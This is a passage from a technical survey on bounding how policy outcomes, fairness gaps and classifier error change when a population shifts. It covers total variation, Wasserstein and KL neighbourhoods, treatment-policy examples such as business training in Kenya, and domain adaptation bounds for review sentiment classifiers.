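The last two columns follow *Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets* (Chen, Berrett and colleagues, 2026), which separates the TV worst case into adding mass at the worst outcome and deleting mass with good outcomes. If people only join, the target is 90% the old population and 10% newcomers, about whom nothing is known, and the worst average is (1 − r)E_Q[f] + r·a*, with r = 0.1. If people only leave, the target is a subset containing 90% of the old population, and the worst average is that of the 90% with the worst outcomes. A hospital that keeps its current patients and takes over a neighbouring clinic only gains patients, so it can use 0.72 instead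 of 0.7 in the top row.

In the row with everyone at 0.5, the figure of 0.05 applies only under covariate shift, with the TV ball around the distribution of patients' characteristics. If each patient has a 50% chance of recovery, the recorded outcomes are half ones and half zeros, and a TV ball around their distribution allows a fall of 0.1.

Kuhn and colleagues also cover a narrower problem, studied by Jiang and Guan (2018) and Shapiro (2017), in which the target may contain only situations that already occur in the source. The extreme value is then the worst outcome in the source. If everyone is at 0.5, the average can't fall, but the top two rows stay the same. *Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Gotoh, Kim and Lim, 2026) shows that for small r, the worst case changes at a rate equal to the gap between the highest and lowest outcomes in the source. For smooth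 divergences such as KL, the corresponding quantity is the standard deviation. The TV rate can therefore depend on very rare cases. If 99% of people are at 0.5 and the rest are split evenly between 0 and 1, the average falls at a rate of 1 at first, but the total fall at r = 0.1 is only 0.0525.

### Keeping two policies in order

A decision-maker often needs to know only which of two policies is better. Let f₁ and f₂ be their outcome functions and D = f₁ − f₂. Each outcome lies in an interval of width R, so D lies between −R and R, an interval of width 2R. The basic inequality applied to D gives

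$$E_P[D]\ \ge\ E_Q[D]-2Rr$$

If one policy's measured advantage over another exceeds 2Rr, where R is the width of the outcome range, that policy remains better on every target population within total variation distance r. For example, if accuracy lies between 0 and 1 and r is 0.1, the better classifier must lead by more than 20 percentage points to guarantee that it stays ahead.

A lead of 15 points can disappear. Suppose two classifiers judge the same people:

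| | Only the first is right | Only the second is right | Both are right | Both are wrong | Accuracy of the first | Accuracy of the second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| Target | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.75 |

The total variation distance is 0.1, and each classifier's accuracy changes by 10 points. The changes are in opposite directions, so the first classifier goes from leading by 15 points to trailing by 5.

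The exact worst case for the lead is E_Q[D] − r(T_r − D*), where T_r is now the average of D over the best r share and D* is its lowest possible value. If the first classifier is right whenever the second is, D* is 0 and no target population can reverse the order, however small the lead. If the two policies' outcomes differ by at most d in every situation, the required margin shrinks to 2dr. Both refinements require knowing how the two policies' outcomes compare on the same cases, which separate test scores don't show.

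### Gaps between groups

The gap in how a policy treats two groups can also change with the population. Demographic parity requires a classifier to accept the same share of each group. If the distribution of group g shifts by at most r_g in TV, that group's acceptance rate changes by at most r_g, so the gap between groups g and h grows by at most r_g + r_h. For example, if the acceptance rates are 0.6 and 0.5 and each group's radius is 0.1, the gap can grow from 0.1 to as much as 0.3.

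To guarantee outcomes for each group, the TV radius has to bound the shift within that group. If a group makes up 5% of the population, a target within an overall TV of 0.05 can replace all of its members, and the group's acceptance rate can go from 1 to 0.

Chen, Raab and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift*, therefore give each group its own limit on the shift. They define the worst-case gap as the largest one over all targets within those limits, for any measure of shift and many definitions of a gap. They then work out particular cases. Under covariate shift, let β_g be the acceptance rate of group g in the source and ω_g the likelihood ratio of its members' features. The demographic parity gap between two groups grows by at most

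$$\sum_g\sqrt{\beta_g(1-\beta_g)\,\mathrm{Var}_Q[\omega_g]}$$

The change in a group's acceptance rate equals the covariance between the likelihood ratio and acceptance, so it is at most the product of their standard deviations. This bound is largest for groups with acceptance rates near one half.

The variance bound can be tighter or looser than the TV bound. For the shift between groups A, B and C in the previous section, TV is 0.3 and the variance of the likelihood ratio is 1.03. At an acceptance rate of 0.5, the variance bound on the change is 0.51, which is looser than the TV bound. At a rate of 0.05 it is 0.22, which is tighter, although the exact limit from the IPB is 0.15.

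The other main case is label shift, where the share of qualified people changes but the features of qualified people and of unqualified people stay the same. A group's acceptance rate then changes by the change in that share times the difference between the true and false positive rates. The TV between the old and new joint distributions of features and labels equals the change in the share. If the share changes by 0.1, and the classifier accepts 80% of qualified people and 10% of unqualified ones, the acceptance rate changes by 0.07, below the TV bound of 0.1. A more accurate classifier has a larger difference between the two rates, so its acceptance rates depend more on the share of qualified people. Label shift doesn't affect equalized odds, which compares true and false positive rates between groups.

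Chen, Raab and colleagues compared these bounds with two simulated populations. In one, applicants just below a threshold τ on a uniform score try to raise their score, each within a budget m. The printed bound for each group is τ(1 − τ) × 2m/3, but 2m/3 is the variance, and their theorem takes the square root of the whole product. With τ = 0.5 and m = 0.1, a group's acceptance rate rises by m/2 = 0.05. If the other group has no budget, the gap between their acceptance rates can grow by 0.05, but the printed bound is only 0.017. With the square root, it is 0.13. TV is also 0.05, and everyone who moves goes from rejected to accepted, so the simple TV bound is exact.

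The other simulation used label shift, with the share of qualified people growing or shrinking depending on how much people benefit from being qualified. The bound was close to the simulated change when the two groups' acceptance rates moved in opposite directions, but too large when they moved together, because it adds the sizes of the two changes regardless of direction. The shift size in the formula came from the simulation, so this tested the inequality but not whether the shift could be predicted.

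They also trained income classifiers on about 1.6 million US census records, with men and women as the groups. For classifiers moved between states, where the features shifted far more than the labels, the covariate shift bound on demographic parity was useful only for some decision thresholds. For classifiers trained on 2014 data and used on 2018 data from the same state, the label shift bound exceeded the actual change but was of the same order of magnitude. Neither assumption held exactly, so these results are encouraging but not a guarantee. *From Fragile to Certified* (2025) audits group fairness under shift with Wasserstein distance instead.

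### Where the radius comes from

Every bound in this section depends on r, which can't be determined from the source data. Chen, Berrett and colleagues make this point about their contamination level, the share of newcomers in the target population.

Statistics can supply part of the radius. Farokhi (2023), in *Distributionally-Robust Optimization with Noisy Data for Discrete Uncertainties Using Total Variation Distance*, uses a radius that contains the distribution behind the data with probability at least 1 − α, given N independent samples and K categories:

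$$r=\sqrt{\frac{\max\{K,\ 2\ln(2/\alpha)\}}{N}}$$

With three kinds of weather, 90 autumn days and α = 0.05, r is 0.29. With 9,000 days, r falls to 0.029, but winter differs from autumn as much as before, because r covers only the error from measuring the source with a finite sample. To cover the real change of population as well, we must add a radius for that change to r, by the triangle inequality.

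One way to choose that second radius is to compute the TV distance between earlier years, or between hospitals, and use the largest value. Chen, Berrett and colleagues similarly used held-out data to choose the contamination level for a model of California house prices. They trained the model on the eastern half of the data, held out blocks of that region to choose the level, and tested the model on the western fifth. Its average error there was 13% lower than that of the best competing method. This is good evidence for tuning on held-out regions, but it covers only one direction of shift, and lower average error is a weaker result than a guarantee. Past shifts are also a poor guide to new kinds of change, such as a pandemic.

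Experts can also estimate the radius, which is the number of patients in every hundred that one would have to replace to get next year's mix. In the statistical literature on imprecise probability, the contamination level means the probability that the source of information is unreliable, which is harder to estimate.

Gotoh and colleagues criticise common ways of setting the radius. They see no reason to expect a conventional confidence level such as 95% to lead to good decisions, since it is chosen without regard to the outcome function. Cross-validation measures only the average cost, not how sensitive that average is. They recommend plotting the average cost against its sensitivity for a range of radii and choosing the radius from the plot.

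Instead of choosing r, one can report the smallest r that would overturn the decision. In the example of the two classifiers, the order flips once r exceeds 0.15/2 = 0.075. If a policy needs an average of at least 0.4, the uniform outcomes in the table can fall short once r exceeds 0.106, and the constant outcomes once r exceeds 0.2. *Sharp Bounds for Treatment Effect Generalization under Outcome Distribution Shift* (2026) reports a similar tipping point for medical trials but measures the shift by likelihood ratios instead of TV. *The Threshold Breakdown Point* (2026) develops a related measure for statistical tests, based on the smallest share of the data that could change the conclusion.

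These radii can be tiny. The website Chatbot Arena ranks language models by people's votes between pairs of answers. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025) found that removing two votes, 0.003% of the total, changed the top model from one version of GPT-4 to another. Removing a share of the data moves its distribution by exactly that share in TV distance, so the tipping radius for first place was at most 0.00003.

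The usefulness of the guarantee depends on the choice of radius r. If r is too small, the real target population lies outside the ball and the guarantee doesn't apply. If r is large enough to be safe, the ball includes populations nobody expects, such as one in which a tenth of the patients all have the worst possible outcome. With a tipping radius, people still have to judge how far the population might shift, but they can do so after seeing how large a shift could change the decision. If a hospital's patient mix usually changes by 0.04 from year to year and differs by 0.3 from that of a hospital in another city, a tipping radius of 0.075 is a reasonable basis for keeping the policy next year, but not for recommending it to the other hospital.

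## A treatment policy carried to a new population

Total variation does not account for how similar two people are, so replacing a patient aged 49 with one aged 50 counts the same as replacing them with one aged 90. A treatment's results often change gradually with age, income or distance from a clinic, so a bound that ignores similarity can be much wider than necessary. Adjaho and Christensen therefore measure the shift with Wasserstein distance in *Externally Valid Policy Choice* (2022, revised November 2026).

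In their setting, each person has characteristics X and two potential outcomes, Y₁ with treatment and Y₀ without it. Only one of the two ever happens. A policy τ treats people with τ(X) = 1 and leaves out people with τ(X) = 0. Its welfare in the source is

$$W(\tau;Q)=E_Q[Y_1\,\tau(X)+Y_0\,(1-\tau(X))]$$

which is the policy's expected outcome. Its robust welfare is the lowest value of W(τ;P) over all targets P within Wasserstein distance ε of Q. Adjaho and Christensen look for the policy with the highest robust welfare.

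### One mile or eight

They illustrate the distance with a programme that gives families cash to improve their children's education. X is the distance from home to school. Without the cash every child scores 50. With it half of the children still score 50 and the other half score 80, whatever the distance. The source is a middle-income country, P₁ is another middle-income country, and P₂ is a low-income country. (The paper uses P for the source and Q and Q′ for the targets.)

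| | 1 mile | 2 miles | 10 miles | TV from Q | KL from Q | Wasserstein-1 from Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source Q | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.10 | | | |
| Target P₁ | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 1.456 | 0.7 |
| Target P₂ | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 1.456 | 5.6 |

In both targets, the share of households at 2 miles is 70 percentage points lower than in the source and no other share falls, so TV is 0.70 for both. KL divergence is also the same for both, since it too depends only on the probabilities. Wasserstein-1 distance also depends on the miles. Turning Q into P₁ moves 70% of households by 1 mile, an average of 0.7 miles per household, while turning Q into P₂ moves the same share by 8 miles, an average of 5.6.

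The first section defined Wasserstein-1 distance by a class of functions, and this calculation used a cost of moving people. The two definitions agree by a theorem called Kantorovich–Rubinstein duality:

$$W_1(P,Q)=\min_{U\sim P,\;V\sim Q}E[d(U,V)]=\sup_{|g(x)-g(y)|\le d(x,y)}|E_P[g]-E_Q[g]|$$

Here d is the distance between two situations. The minimum is over all couplings, and the supremum is over all functions that change by at most 1 per unit of d.

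One direction has a short proof. Take any coupling of U and V and any such function g. Then

$$E_P[g]-E_Q[g]=E[g(U)-g(V)]\le E[d(U,V)]$$

This holds for every g and every coupling, so the largest difference in averages is at most the smallest average distance moved. It is harder to prove that some coupling achieves equality, but we can check this by hand in the example. If g is the distance to school, its average is 2.7 miles in Q, 2.0 in P₁ and 8.3 in P₂. The differences from Q are 0.7 and 5.6 miles, which equal the smallest average distances moved.

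For an outcome function that changes by at most L per unit of distance, the IPM bound from the first section becomes

$$|E_P[f]-E_Q[f]|\le L\cdot W_1(P,Q)$$

The TV class contains a function that is 0 at 2 miles and 1 at 1 mile, and another that is 0 at 2 miles and 1 at 10 miles. A shift from 2 miles to 1 mile can therefore change the expected outcome as much as a shift from 2 miles to 10 miles. A function in the Lipschitz class can differ by up to 8 between 2 and 10 miles, but by at most 1 between 1 and 2 miles.

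### When smoothness gives the better bound

If average scores lie between 50 and 80, then R is 30 and the TV bound is 30 × 0.70 = 21 points for both targets. The Lipschitz bound depends on how steeply scores can change with distance.

| Steepness L, in points per mile | Lipschitz bound for P₁ | Lipschitz bound for P₂ | TV bound for either |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.4 | 11.2 | 21 |
| 10 | 7 | 56 | 21 |
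| 40 | 28 | 224 | 21 |

The Lipschitz bound is smaller than the total variation bound when W₁/TV is less than R/L. W₁/TV is the average distance that the displaced people move, which is 1 mile for P₁ and 8 miles for P₂. R/L is the shortest distance over which the outcome could cross its whole range, which is 3 miles at 10 points per mile. The Lipschitz bound is therefore the smaller one for P₁ and the larger one for P₂.

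If the outcome is both bounded and Lipschitz, both bounds hold, so the smaller one always holds. A single calculation can beat them both. Two people's outcomes differ by at most L times the distance between them and also by at most R, so the average changes by at most

$$\min_{U\sim P,\;V\sim Q}E\big[\min\{L\,d(U,V),\,R\}\big]$$

The capped distance obeys the triangle inequality, so the duality theorem applies to it and the bound is tight for this class. The capped bound helps most when some people move a little and others move a long way. For example, a second source, Q₀, has 20% of households at 1 mile, 80% at 2 miles and none at 10. To reach P₁, 60% of households move by 1 mile and 10% move by 8. With L = 10, the TV bound is 21, the Lipschitz bound is 14, and the capped bound is 0.6 × 10 + 0.1 × 30 = 9. The expected outcome changes by exactly 9 if the scores at 1, 2 and 10 miles are 60,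 50 and 80.

### The size of the neighbourhood

Adjaho and Christensen's distance between two people adds up the differences in Y₀, in Y₁ and in characteristics. Two people's treatment effects, Y₁ − Y₀, differ by at most this distance, so the treatment effect is a Lipschitz function with L = 1. The average treatment effect can therefore differ by at most ε between the source and any target in the neighbourhood of radius ε. This bound is tight, because lowering everyone's treated outcome by ε moves the population a distance of exactly ε and lowers the average effect by ε. Policymakers can therefore set the radius to the largest change in the average treatment effect that they want to guard against. The average untreated outcome can also change by at most ε, which helps when someone has measured outcomes for untreated people in the target.

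When outcomes are bounded, the range of possible average effects changes only where it would extend past −R or R. In their Appendix B, the lowest average effect is the larger of −R and the source effect minus ε, and the highest is the smaller of R and the source effect plus ε. With outcomes between 0 and 1 (so R = 1) and a source effect of 0.3, a radius of ε = 0.5 allows effects from −0.2 to 0.8. A radius of 0.9 allows effects from −0.6 to 1, so the effect can rise by only 0.7. When outcomes have a floor but no ceiling, as earnings do, the original result holds in full.

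If outcomes shift but characteristics don't, every policy's robust welfare is its source welfare minus ε, or the lowest possible outcome if that is higher. The policy with the highest source welfare then also has the highest robust welfare. It may not be the best policy in every target, because the worst target for one policy lowers that policy's outcomes and can leave another policy's outcomes unchanged.

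### Cutoffs

Ranking policies is harder when characteristics can shift too. A policy that treats people on one side of a cutoff creates a jump in the outcome there, even if Y₀ and Y₁ are smooth, so the outcome under that policy has no finite Lipschitz constant L.

Suppose the programme pays only families who live at least 1.5 miles from school. In the source, 90% of families qualify and the average score is 50 + 15 × 0.9 = 63.5. The average is the same in P₂, the distant target, where 90% also qualify. In P₁, the nearby target, only 20% qualify, so the average falls by 10.5 points to 53. This fall equals the TV bound for a range from 50 to 65, the average scores without and with the cash.

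Because of this jump, a small shift in the population can cause a large loss of welfare. Suppose one mile counts as much as one point, as in the table's distances, and the neighbourhood has radius ε = 0.1. A family at 2 miles loses the payment if it moves half a mile, so this radius allows 20% of families to lose it. In the worst case, all of them have a child who would have gained 30 points, and welfare falls by 0.2 × 30 = 6 points, even though the average treatment effect can change by at most 0.1. If every child gained 15 points instead of half gaining 30, welfare would fall by only 3 points. Welfare before the shift is the same in both cases, so two policies with the same welfare in an experiment can differ greatly in how well they carry over.

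Adjaho and Christensen's formula covers the general case for unbounded outcomes:

$$RW(\tau;Q)=\sup_{\eta\ge1}\;E_Q\big[\min\{Y_0+\eta\,h_0(X),\;Y_1+\eta\,h_1(X)\}\big]-\eta\,\varepsilon$$

Here h₀ is a person's distance to the nearest untreated characteristics, h₁ is the distance to the nearest treated ones, and η is the welfare lost per unit of distance at the margin, which is 60 in the example. For a policy that treats everyone, h₀ is infinite and the loss is ε. The same cutoff rule gives equal welfare in two artificial populations, but robust welfare initially falls by 5ε in the one where the rule carries over badly and by 2.5ε in the other.

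The result depends on how one converts miles into points. When the units aren't comparable, one recommendation is to rescale the characteristics so that they vary as much as untreated outcomes do. This is a sensible default, but it may not match how populations really change.

### Business training in Kenya

Adjaho and Christensen applied the method to an experiment by McKenzie and Puerto (2021), who offered business training to women running small firms in rural Kenya. The sample has 2,009 firms, 1,096 of them in the training group. A year later, the training had raised profits by about 157 Kenyan shillings, roughly 11% of what untrained firms earned.

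To choose a radius, they looked at the untrained firms, whose average earnings rose from 1,467 shillings after one year to 1,493 after three, or 13 a year. A policymaker acting four years after the experiment might therefore use a radius of about 50, a little under a third of the first-year effect.

This estimate is probably too small, because by weak duality a difference in averages is only a lower bound on the Wasserstein distance. Profits could rise in some firms and fall in others while the average hardly moves, and the true distance would then be larger. Two averages from a single region are also weak evidence about another region or a recession.

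The candidate policies choose firms by their profits before the experiment. The one with the highest estimated welfare trains the 98% of firms with profits between 40 and 3,034 shillings. Its robust welfare depends on how firms' profits with training relate to their profits without it. An experiment can't measure this relationship because each firm is either trained or not. Adjaho and Christensen therefore computed robust welfare for two extremes, a favourable one in which firms keep the same profit rank with and without training, and an unfavourable one in which the ranks reverse.

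Even in the favourable case, at every radius tested from 1 shilling up, the selective policy did much worse than training everyone. At a radius of 25, its robust welfare was more than 100 shillings below its welfare in the experiment, whereas training everyone lost only 25. The upper cutoff lies just above a large cluster of firms with very different gains, so a small shift in earlier profits can exclude firms that would have gained a lot. The selective policy still beat training nobody up to a radius of about 70. Training everyone has a worst-case gain of 157 − 50 = 107 shillings at the suggested radius.

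Policies designed for robustness hardly helped. At radii of 0.1 and 0.5, the best one moved the upper cutoff to 3,299 and 3,246 shillings respectively, and beat training everyone by less than 10 shillings. Training everyone was best from a radius of 1, or from 0.5 in the unfavourable case. The selective policy's robust welfare also fell much faster in the unfavourable case, because the estimated effects varied far more between firms (a standard deviation of 3,225 shillings, compared with 707). The case for training everyone is strong here because the selective policy leaves out only 2% of firms and saves little money. If it left out half of them, the cost of training, which this comparison ignores, could reverse the conclusion.

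### Neighbourhoods built from likelihood ratios

Most other work on robust treatment policies limits some average of the likelihood ratio between target and source. Si and colleagues (2020) limit the KL divergence between the joint distributions of outcomes and characteristics. Mo and colleagues (2021) let only the characteristics shift. Qi and colleagues (2023) limit the ratio itself. *Distributionally-Robust Policy Learning with Observational Data* (Mandal, 2026) treats limits on KL divergence, chi-squared divergence and conditional value-at-risk in one framework, again for shifts in characteristics. In its experiments, modelled on a Californian welfare-to-work programme, the robust policies did better than ordinary welfare maximisation under a deliberate shift between counties and stayed competitive without a shift.

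One advantage of KL is that it separates into a part for characteristics and a part for outcomes given characteristics. Wang, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Policy Learning under Concept Drifts*, use this. They argue that a limit on the joint distribution can be needlessly cautious, because one can often observe the target's characteristics and simply reweight the source to match. They allow only outcomes given characteristics to shift, by at most δ in KL. For an outcome Y under the policy, their worst case at each value of X simplifies to

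$$\max_{\alpha>0}\;\Big\{-\alpha\log E_Q\big[e^{-Y/\alpha}\mid X\big]-\alpha\,\delta\Big\}$$

If 80% of a group recovered in the source and δ is 0.1, the recovery rate can fall to about 60%. If everyone in the group recovered, the formula gives 100% however large δ is, because failure has probability zero in the source and so must have probability zero in any distribution at finite KL divergence from it. Wang and colleagues' assumptions exclude such groups. With a Wasserstein or TV radius of 0.05, the rate in that group could fall to 95%.

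The same restriction applies to people. Adjaho and Christensen point out that the KL divergence of P₁, P₂ and even the original source Q from Q₀ is infinite, since Q₀ has no one living 10 miles from school, so no KL neighbourhood of Q₀, however large, contains any of them. They add that similar criticisms apply to other divergences of this kind. This is only partly true of TV, which ignores distance, as the table shows, but stays finite when a population includes situations absent from Q₀. The TV distance between Q₀ and Q is 0.1, so a TV neighbourhood of that radius includes Q.

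*Distributionally Robust Policy Learning with Wasserstein Distance* (Kido, 2022) combines the two approaches. The distribution of outcomes given characteristics can move by a Wasserstein distance of up to ε, so the target can contain outcomes that never occurred in the source, but not characteristics that were absent from it. The limit applies separately to each value of the characteristics, which can change how policies rank when outcomes have a lower bound. Suppose two equally large groups have average outcomes of 0.5 and 0.5 under one policy, and 0.9 and 0.05 under another, on a scale from 0 to 1. With ε = 0.2, the worst-case averages are 0.3 for the first policy and (0.7 + 0)/2 = 0.35 for the second, so the second now ranks higher, although its average was lower in the source. Adjaho and Christensen instead limit the average shift across the whole population to ε, which gives worst cases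 of 0.3 and 0.275 and keeps the first policy ahead. On data from welfare-to-work experiments in the early 1980s, Kido's robust policy achieved higher welfare in the target than a policy that assumed unchanged outcomes given characteristics.

### People absent from the source

Sometimes the target's characteristics are known and the only problem is that some of its people have no counterpart in the source. Let s be their share of the target. If outcomes given characteristics stay the same, reweighting the source gives the average outcome m of everyone else, and the newcomers' average can be anything from a to b. The target average therefore lies between

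$$(1-s)\,m+s\,a\quad\text{and}\quad(1-s)\,m+s\,b$$

This interval has width sR. Economists call such limits Manski bounds, after Charles Manski, who applied them to treatment effects in 1990. The newcomers have probability s in the target and 0 in the source, so TV between the two populations is at least s. The TV interval extends R times TV in both directions, so it is at least twice as wide before it is cut off at a and b.

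The same reasoning applies to outcomes under treatments people did not receive. Ding's *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) shows that if we assume only that outcomes are bounded, the interval for an average treatment effect has width R, half the 2R implied by the range alone. Each person is missing only one outcome, the untreated outcome for treated people and the treated outcome for everyone else. These intervals always include zero because the missing outcomes could cancel any difference, though Ding says only that they often do.

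Suppose the cash programme pays every family, with Q₀ as the source and P₂ as the target. Families at 1 and 2 miles average 65 points. The other 80% of the target lives at 10 miles, where the average could be anywhere from 50 to 80. The target average is therefore between 0.2 × 65 + 0.8 × 50 = 53 and 0.2 × 65 + 0.8 × 80 = 77, a width of 24 points.

A smoothness assumption narrows the interval. Khan, Saveski and Ugander (2024), in *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap*, assume that the average outcome μ(x) changes by at most L per unit of distance. For someone with characteristics x outside the source, the lowest possible average is then

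$$\max\Big\{a,\ \sup_{x'\in\,\text{source}}\big[\mu(x')-L\,d(x,x')\big]\Big\}$$

and the highest follows in the same way. Each source point x′ sets a limit, and the tightest one applies. Limits that newcomers place on each other never help, by the triangle inequality, since a limit that passes through another newcomer takes a detour. The same formula therefore gives the sharpest possible bound for the whole group.

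The source families nearest to those at 10 miles live 8 miles closer to school. If scores change by at most 1 point per mile, the distant children average between 57 and 73, and the target average lies between 58.6 and 71.4. This narrows the interval from 24 points to 12.8. If scores can change by 1.875 points per mile or more, the smoothness assumption adds nothing, because the distant children's average could then reach either end of the range.

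Khan and colleagues tested this on visits to Yahoo's front page from May 2009, when the site chose articles at random. They treated the data as if the site had never shown less promising articles to users who seemed unlikely to click, then estimated the click rate of policies that did show them. Between 4.3% and 16.8% of visits had no counterpart for at least some articles. With L = 1, the intervals were 73.5% to 91.5% narrower than the Manski bounds. This assumption was weak for two users who differed by the maximum amount in one characteristic, because one user's click rate then placed no limit on the other's.

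The steepness L plays the same role as the radius r did for TV. Data from the source can show that L is too small, but not that it is large enough, because outcomes might change faster among people whom the source didn't include. In a test on yeast data, the fitted outcomes were steeper than L = 1 allowed in every sample of 10,000, so no valid interval existed. With L = 3, the interval contained the true value, within a tolerance of 0.01, in 96.9% of samples, close to the 99.2% without any smoothness assumption.

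The smoothness bounds also need more data than the Manski bounds. The Manski bounds require estimating only an average, and their squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/n for a sample of size n. Khan and colleagues prove that the squared error of the smoothness bounds can't shrink faster than n^(−2/(d+2)) with d characteristics. With five characteristics, halving the typical error takes about 128 times as much data, compared with 4 times for the Manski bounds.

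They advise against fixing L in advance; one can instead ask how large L could be before the decision changes. For example, if the website required a click rate of at least 4.5%, the data supported adopting one of the policies as long as L was at most 0.5. Someone who knows the readers then has to judge whether click rates could change faster than that.

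## A text classifier moved to a new kind of text

The calculations that worked for three kinds of weather don't work for text, because nobody can list every possible product review, let alone give each one a probability. But a company that has trained a sentiment classifier, which labels reviews as positive or negative, on book reviews can easily collect thousands of unlabelled kitchenware reviews. In *A theory of learning from different domains*, Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010) studied what one can learn from such reviews about the classifier's error rate on kitchenware.

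The policy is the classifier h, a situation is a review x, and the outcome is 1 if h misclassifies the review and 0 otherwise, so the range R is 1. Let ε_Q(h) and ε_P(h) be the error rates in the source and the target, and let y_Q(x) and y_P(x) be the correct labels. The two labels can differ for the same words. For example, "It kept me awake all night" is praise in a review of a thriller but a complaint in a review of a fridge.

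### The bound with total variation

The starting point is

$$\varepsilon_P(h)\le\varepsilon_Q(h)+\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)+\min\big\{E_Q|y_Q-y_P|,\;E_P|y_Q-y_P|\big\}$$

The target error and the source error differ in both the distribution of reviews and the labels. Changing the distribution changes the error by at most TV, by the basic inequality. Changing the labels changes it by at most the share of reviews on which the two sets of labels differ. That share is measured in the source or the target, depending on which change comes first, so we can take the smaller one. Ben-David and colleagues use the full summed difference, 2 TV, but the bound needs only TV, as in *Lecture 2* (Tian, 2024).

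They replaced TV for two reasons. TV is a maximum over every possible set of reviews, including sets that no classifier in use could pick out, so it is needlessly large. It also cannot be estimated accurately from finite samples without assumptions about the distributions. Almost no book review matches a kitchenware review word for word, so the TV between the two distributions of reviews is close to 1 and the bound is vacuous.

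### Counting only what the classifiers can express

Let H be the class of classifiers under consideration, such as all linear classifiers, which give each word a weight and add up the weights. The replacement distance is the largest change in how often two members of H disagree:

$$d(P,Q)=\max_{h,h'\in H}\big|P(h\neq h')-Q(h\neq h')\big|$$

This is an IPM. Each of its test functions equals 1 where some pair of classifiers disagrees and 0 elsewhere. (Ben-David and colleagues define the HΔH-divergence as twice this quantity and then halve it in the bound.)

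Let h* be the classifier in H with the lowest combined error, and let λ = ε_Q(h*) + ε_P(h*) be that error. The bound takes three steps:

1. If h is wrong about a target review, then either h* is wrong too or the two disagree. So ε_P(h) ≤ ε_P(h*) + P(h ≠ h*).
2. The rate at which h and h* disagree changes by at most d, so P(h ≠ h*) ≤ Q(h ≠ h*) + d.
3. If h and h* disagree about a source review, one of them is wrong. So Q(h ≠ h*) ≤ ε_Q(h) + ε_Q(h*).

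Together they give

$$\varepsilon_P(h)\le\varepsilon_Q(h)+d(P,Q)+\lambda$$

Step 2 compares classifiers with each other and not with the correct labels, so unlabelled reviews are enough to estimate d. Only λ requires labels from the target.

Suppose the rules in H depend only on whether a review contains the word "great". Two such rules can disagree on all reviews, on none, on those with the word or on those without it. If 30% of book reviews and 45% of kitchenware reviews contain the word, d is 0.15, although TV is about 1. But these rules are crude, and if the best one misclassifies 35% of book reviews and 30% of kitchenware reviews, λ is 0.65 and the bound is 0.35 + 0.15 + 0.65 = 1.15, which is vacuous. A richer class might contain a classifier with a 10% error rate in both domains and have a d of 0.4, for a bound of 0.1 + 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.7. If H contains every possible classifier, d equals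 TV, which is about 1, and the bound is vacuous.

When λ is 0, steps 1 and 3 are exact, and the target error reaches the bound if h and h* are the pair whose disagreement rises the most. The classifier h isn't trained to maximize that rise, so the bound is usually loose.

### Measuring the distance with another classifier

Searching over pairs of classifiers is hard, so in practice researchers train a single classifier to tell the domains apart. They label source reviews 0 and target reviews 1, train on part of the data and count the errors. The estimated distance is

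$$1-(\text{share of source reviews misassigned}+\text{share of target reviews misassigned})$$

If the best classifier in H misassigns 10% of each kind of text, the distance is 0.8, and if it does no better than guessing, the distance is 0. With no limit on H, the distance would equal TV, because the smallest possible chance of misjudging where an example came from is (1 − TV)/2.

A weak domain classifier understates the distance, because the distance is a maximum over all classifiers in H and training tries only one of them. If the trained classifier misassigns 25% of the texts from each domain and another in H would misassign only 10%, the estimate is 0.5 instead of 0.8. Finding the linear classifier with the fewest errors is computationally intractable in general, so Ben-David and colleagues' estimate is only a lower bound on the distance, while their theorem needs an upper bound. A small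 estimate can therefore mean that the domains are similar or that the domain classifier is poor. *Contrast transfer functions help quantify neural network out-of-distribution generalization in HRTEM* (2025), a study of electron microscope images, recommends training as good a domain classifier as possible for this reason. *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data* (2025), which compares sets of texts in the same way, notes that the classifier's design determines which differences it can capture.

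Scoring the domain classifier on the reviews it trained on has the opposite effect, because a flexible classifier can memorise them. The theorem allows for this with an extra term,

$$4\sqrt{\frac{2v\log(2m)+\log(2/\delta)}{m}}$$

where m is the number of unlabelled reviews from each domain, 1 − δ is the probability that the bound holds, and v is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the class is. For a linear classifier with 1,600 words, v is 1,601. With 5,500 reviews per domain the term is about 9, in a bound on a number that can't exceed 1. Reducing it to 0.1 would take about 100 million reviews per domain.

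Ben-David and colleagues therefore used an approximate version of the bound in their experiments. They left out λ because a single classifier that gives positive weight to positive words should work for every product. Their data were Amazon reviews of clothing, books, DVDs, kitchenware and electronics, with 1,600 labelled and 5,000 to 6,000 unlabelled reviews for each product type. Reviews with one or two stars counted as negative and those with four or five as positive. Clothing was always the target. They trained linear classifiers on mixtures of source and target reviews, varied the weight on the target reviews, and compared the test error with this approximation.

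More distant source domains led to higher error on clothing. For books and DVDs, the distance alone was well above one half, the error rate of a coin toss, so the size of the bound was uninformative. The bound was more useful for choosing the weight, because the weight that minimised the approximate bound also gave a low test error in each comparison. The formula also implies that with a VC dimension of 1,601 and a total divergence of 0.715, source reviews stop helping once there are about 3,130 labelled target reviews. The experiments also showed source data becoming useless. These results are reasonable evidence that the distance can rank source domains, but they come from one target domain and four sources.

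### Estimating other distances from samples

The other distances from the first section also have to be estimated from samples. *On the empirical estimation of integral probability metrics* (Sriperumbudur, Fukumizu and colleagues, 2012) treats two samples as if they were the full distributions and computes the IPM between them. This fails for TV because two samples from continuous distributions almost never share a value, so a test function can equal 1 on every point in one sample and 0 on every point in the other. The estimate is then 1, its maximum, however large the samples are. Much the same happens with text. If a set of book reviews is split at random into two halves, the estimated TV between them is about 1, although both halves come from the same distribution.

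Restricting the test functions solves the problem, because nearby points must then have similar values.

| Distance | Test functions | How to compute the estimate | Error with n samples of each, in D dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| TV | Values in an interval of width 1 | Always 1 for continuous data | Doesn't shrink |
| Wasserstein-1 | Steepness at most 1 | Linear program | At most of order n^(−1/D) for D > 2 |
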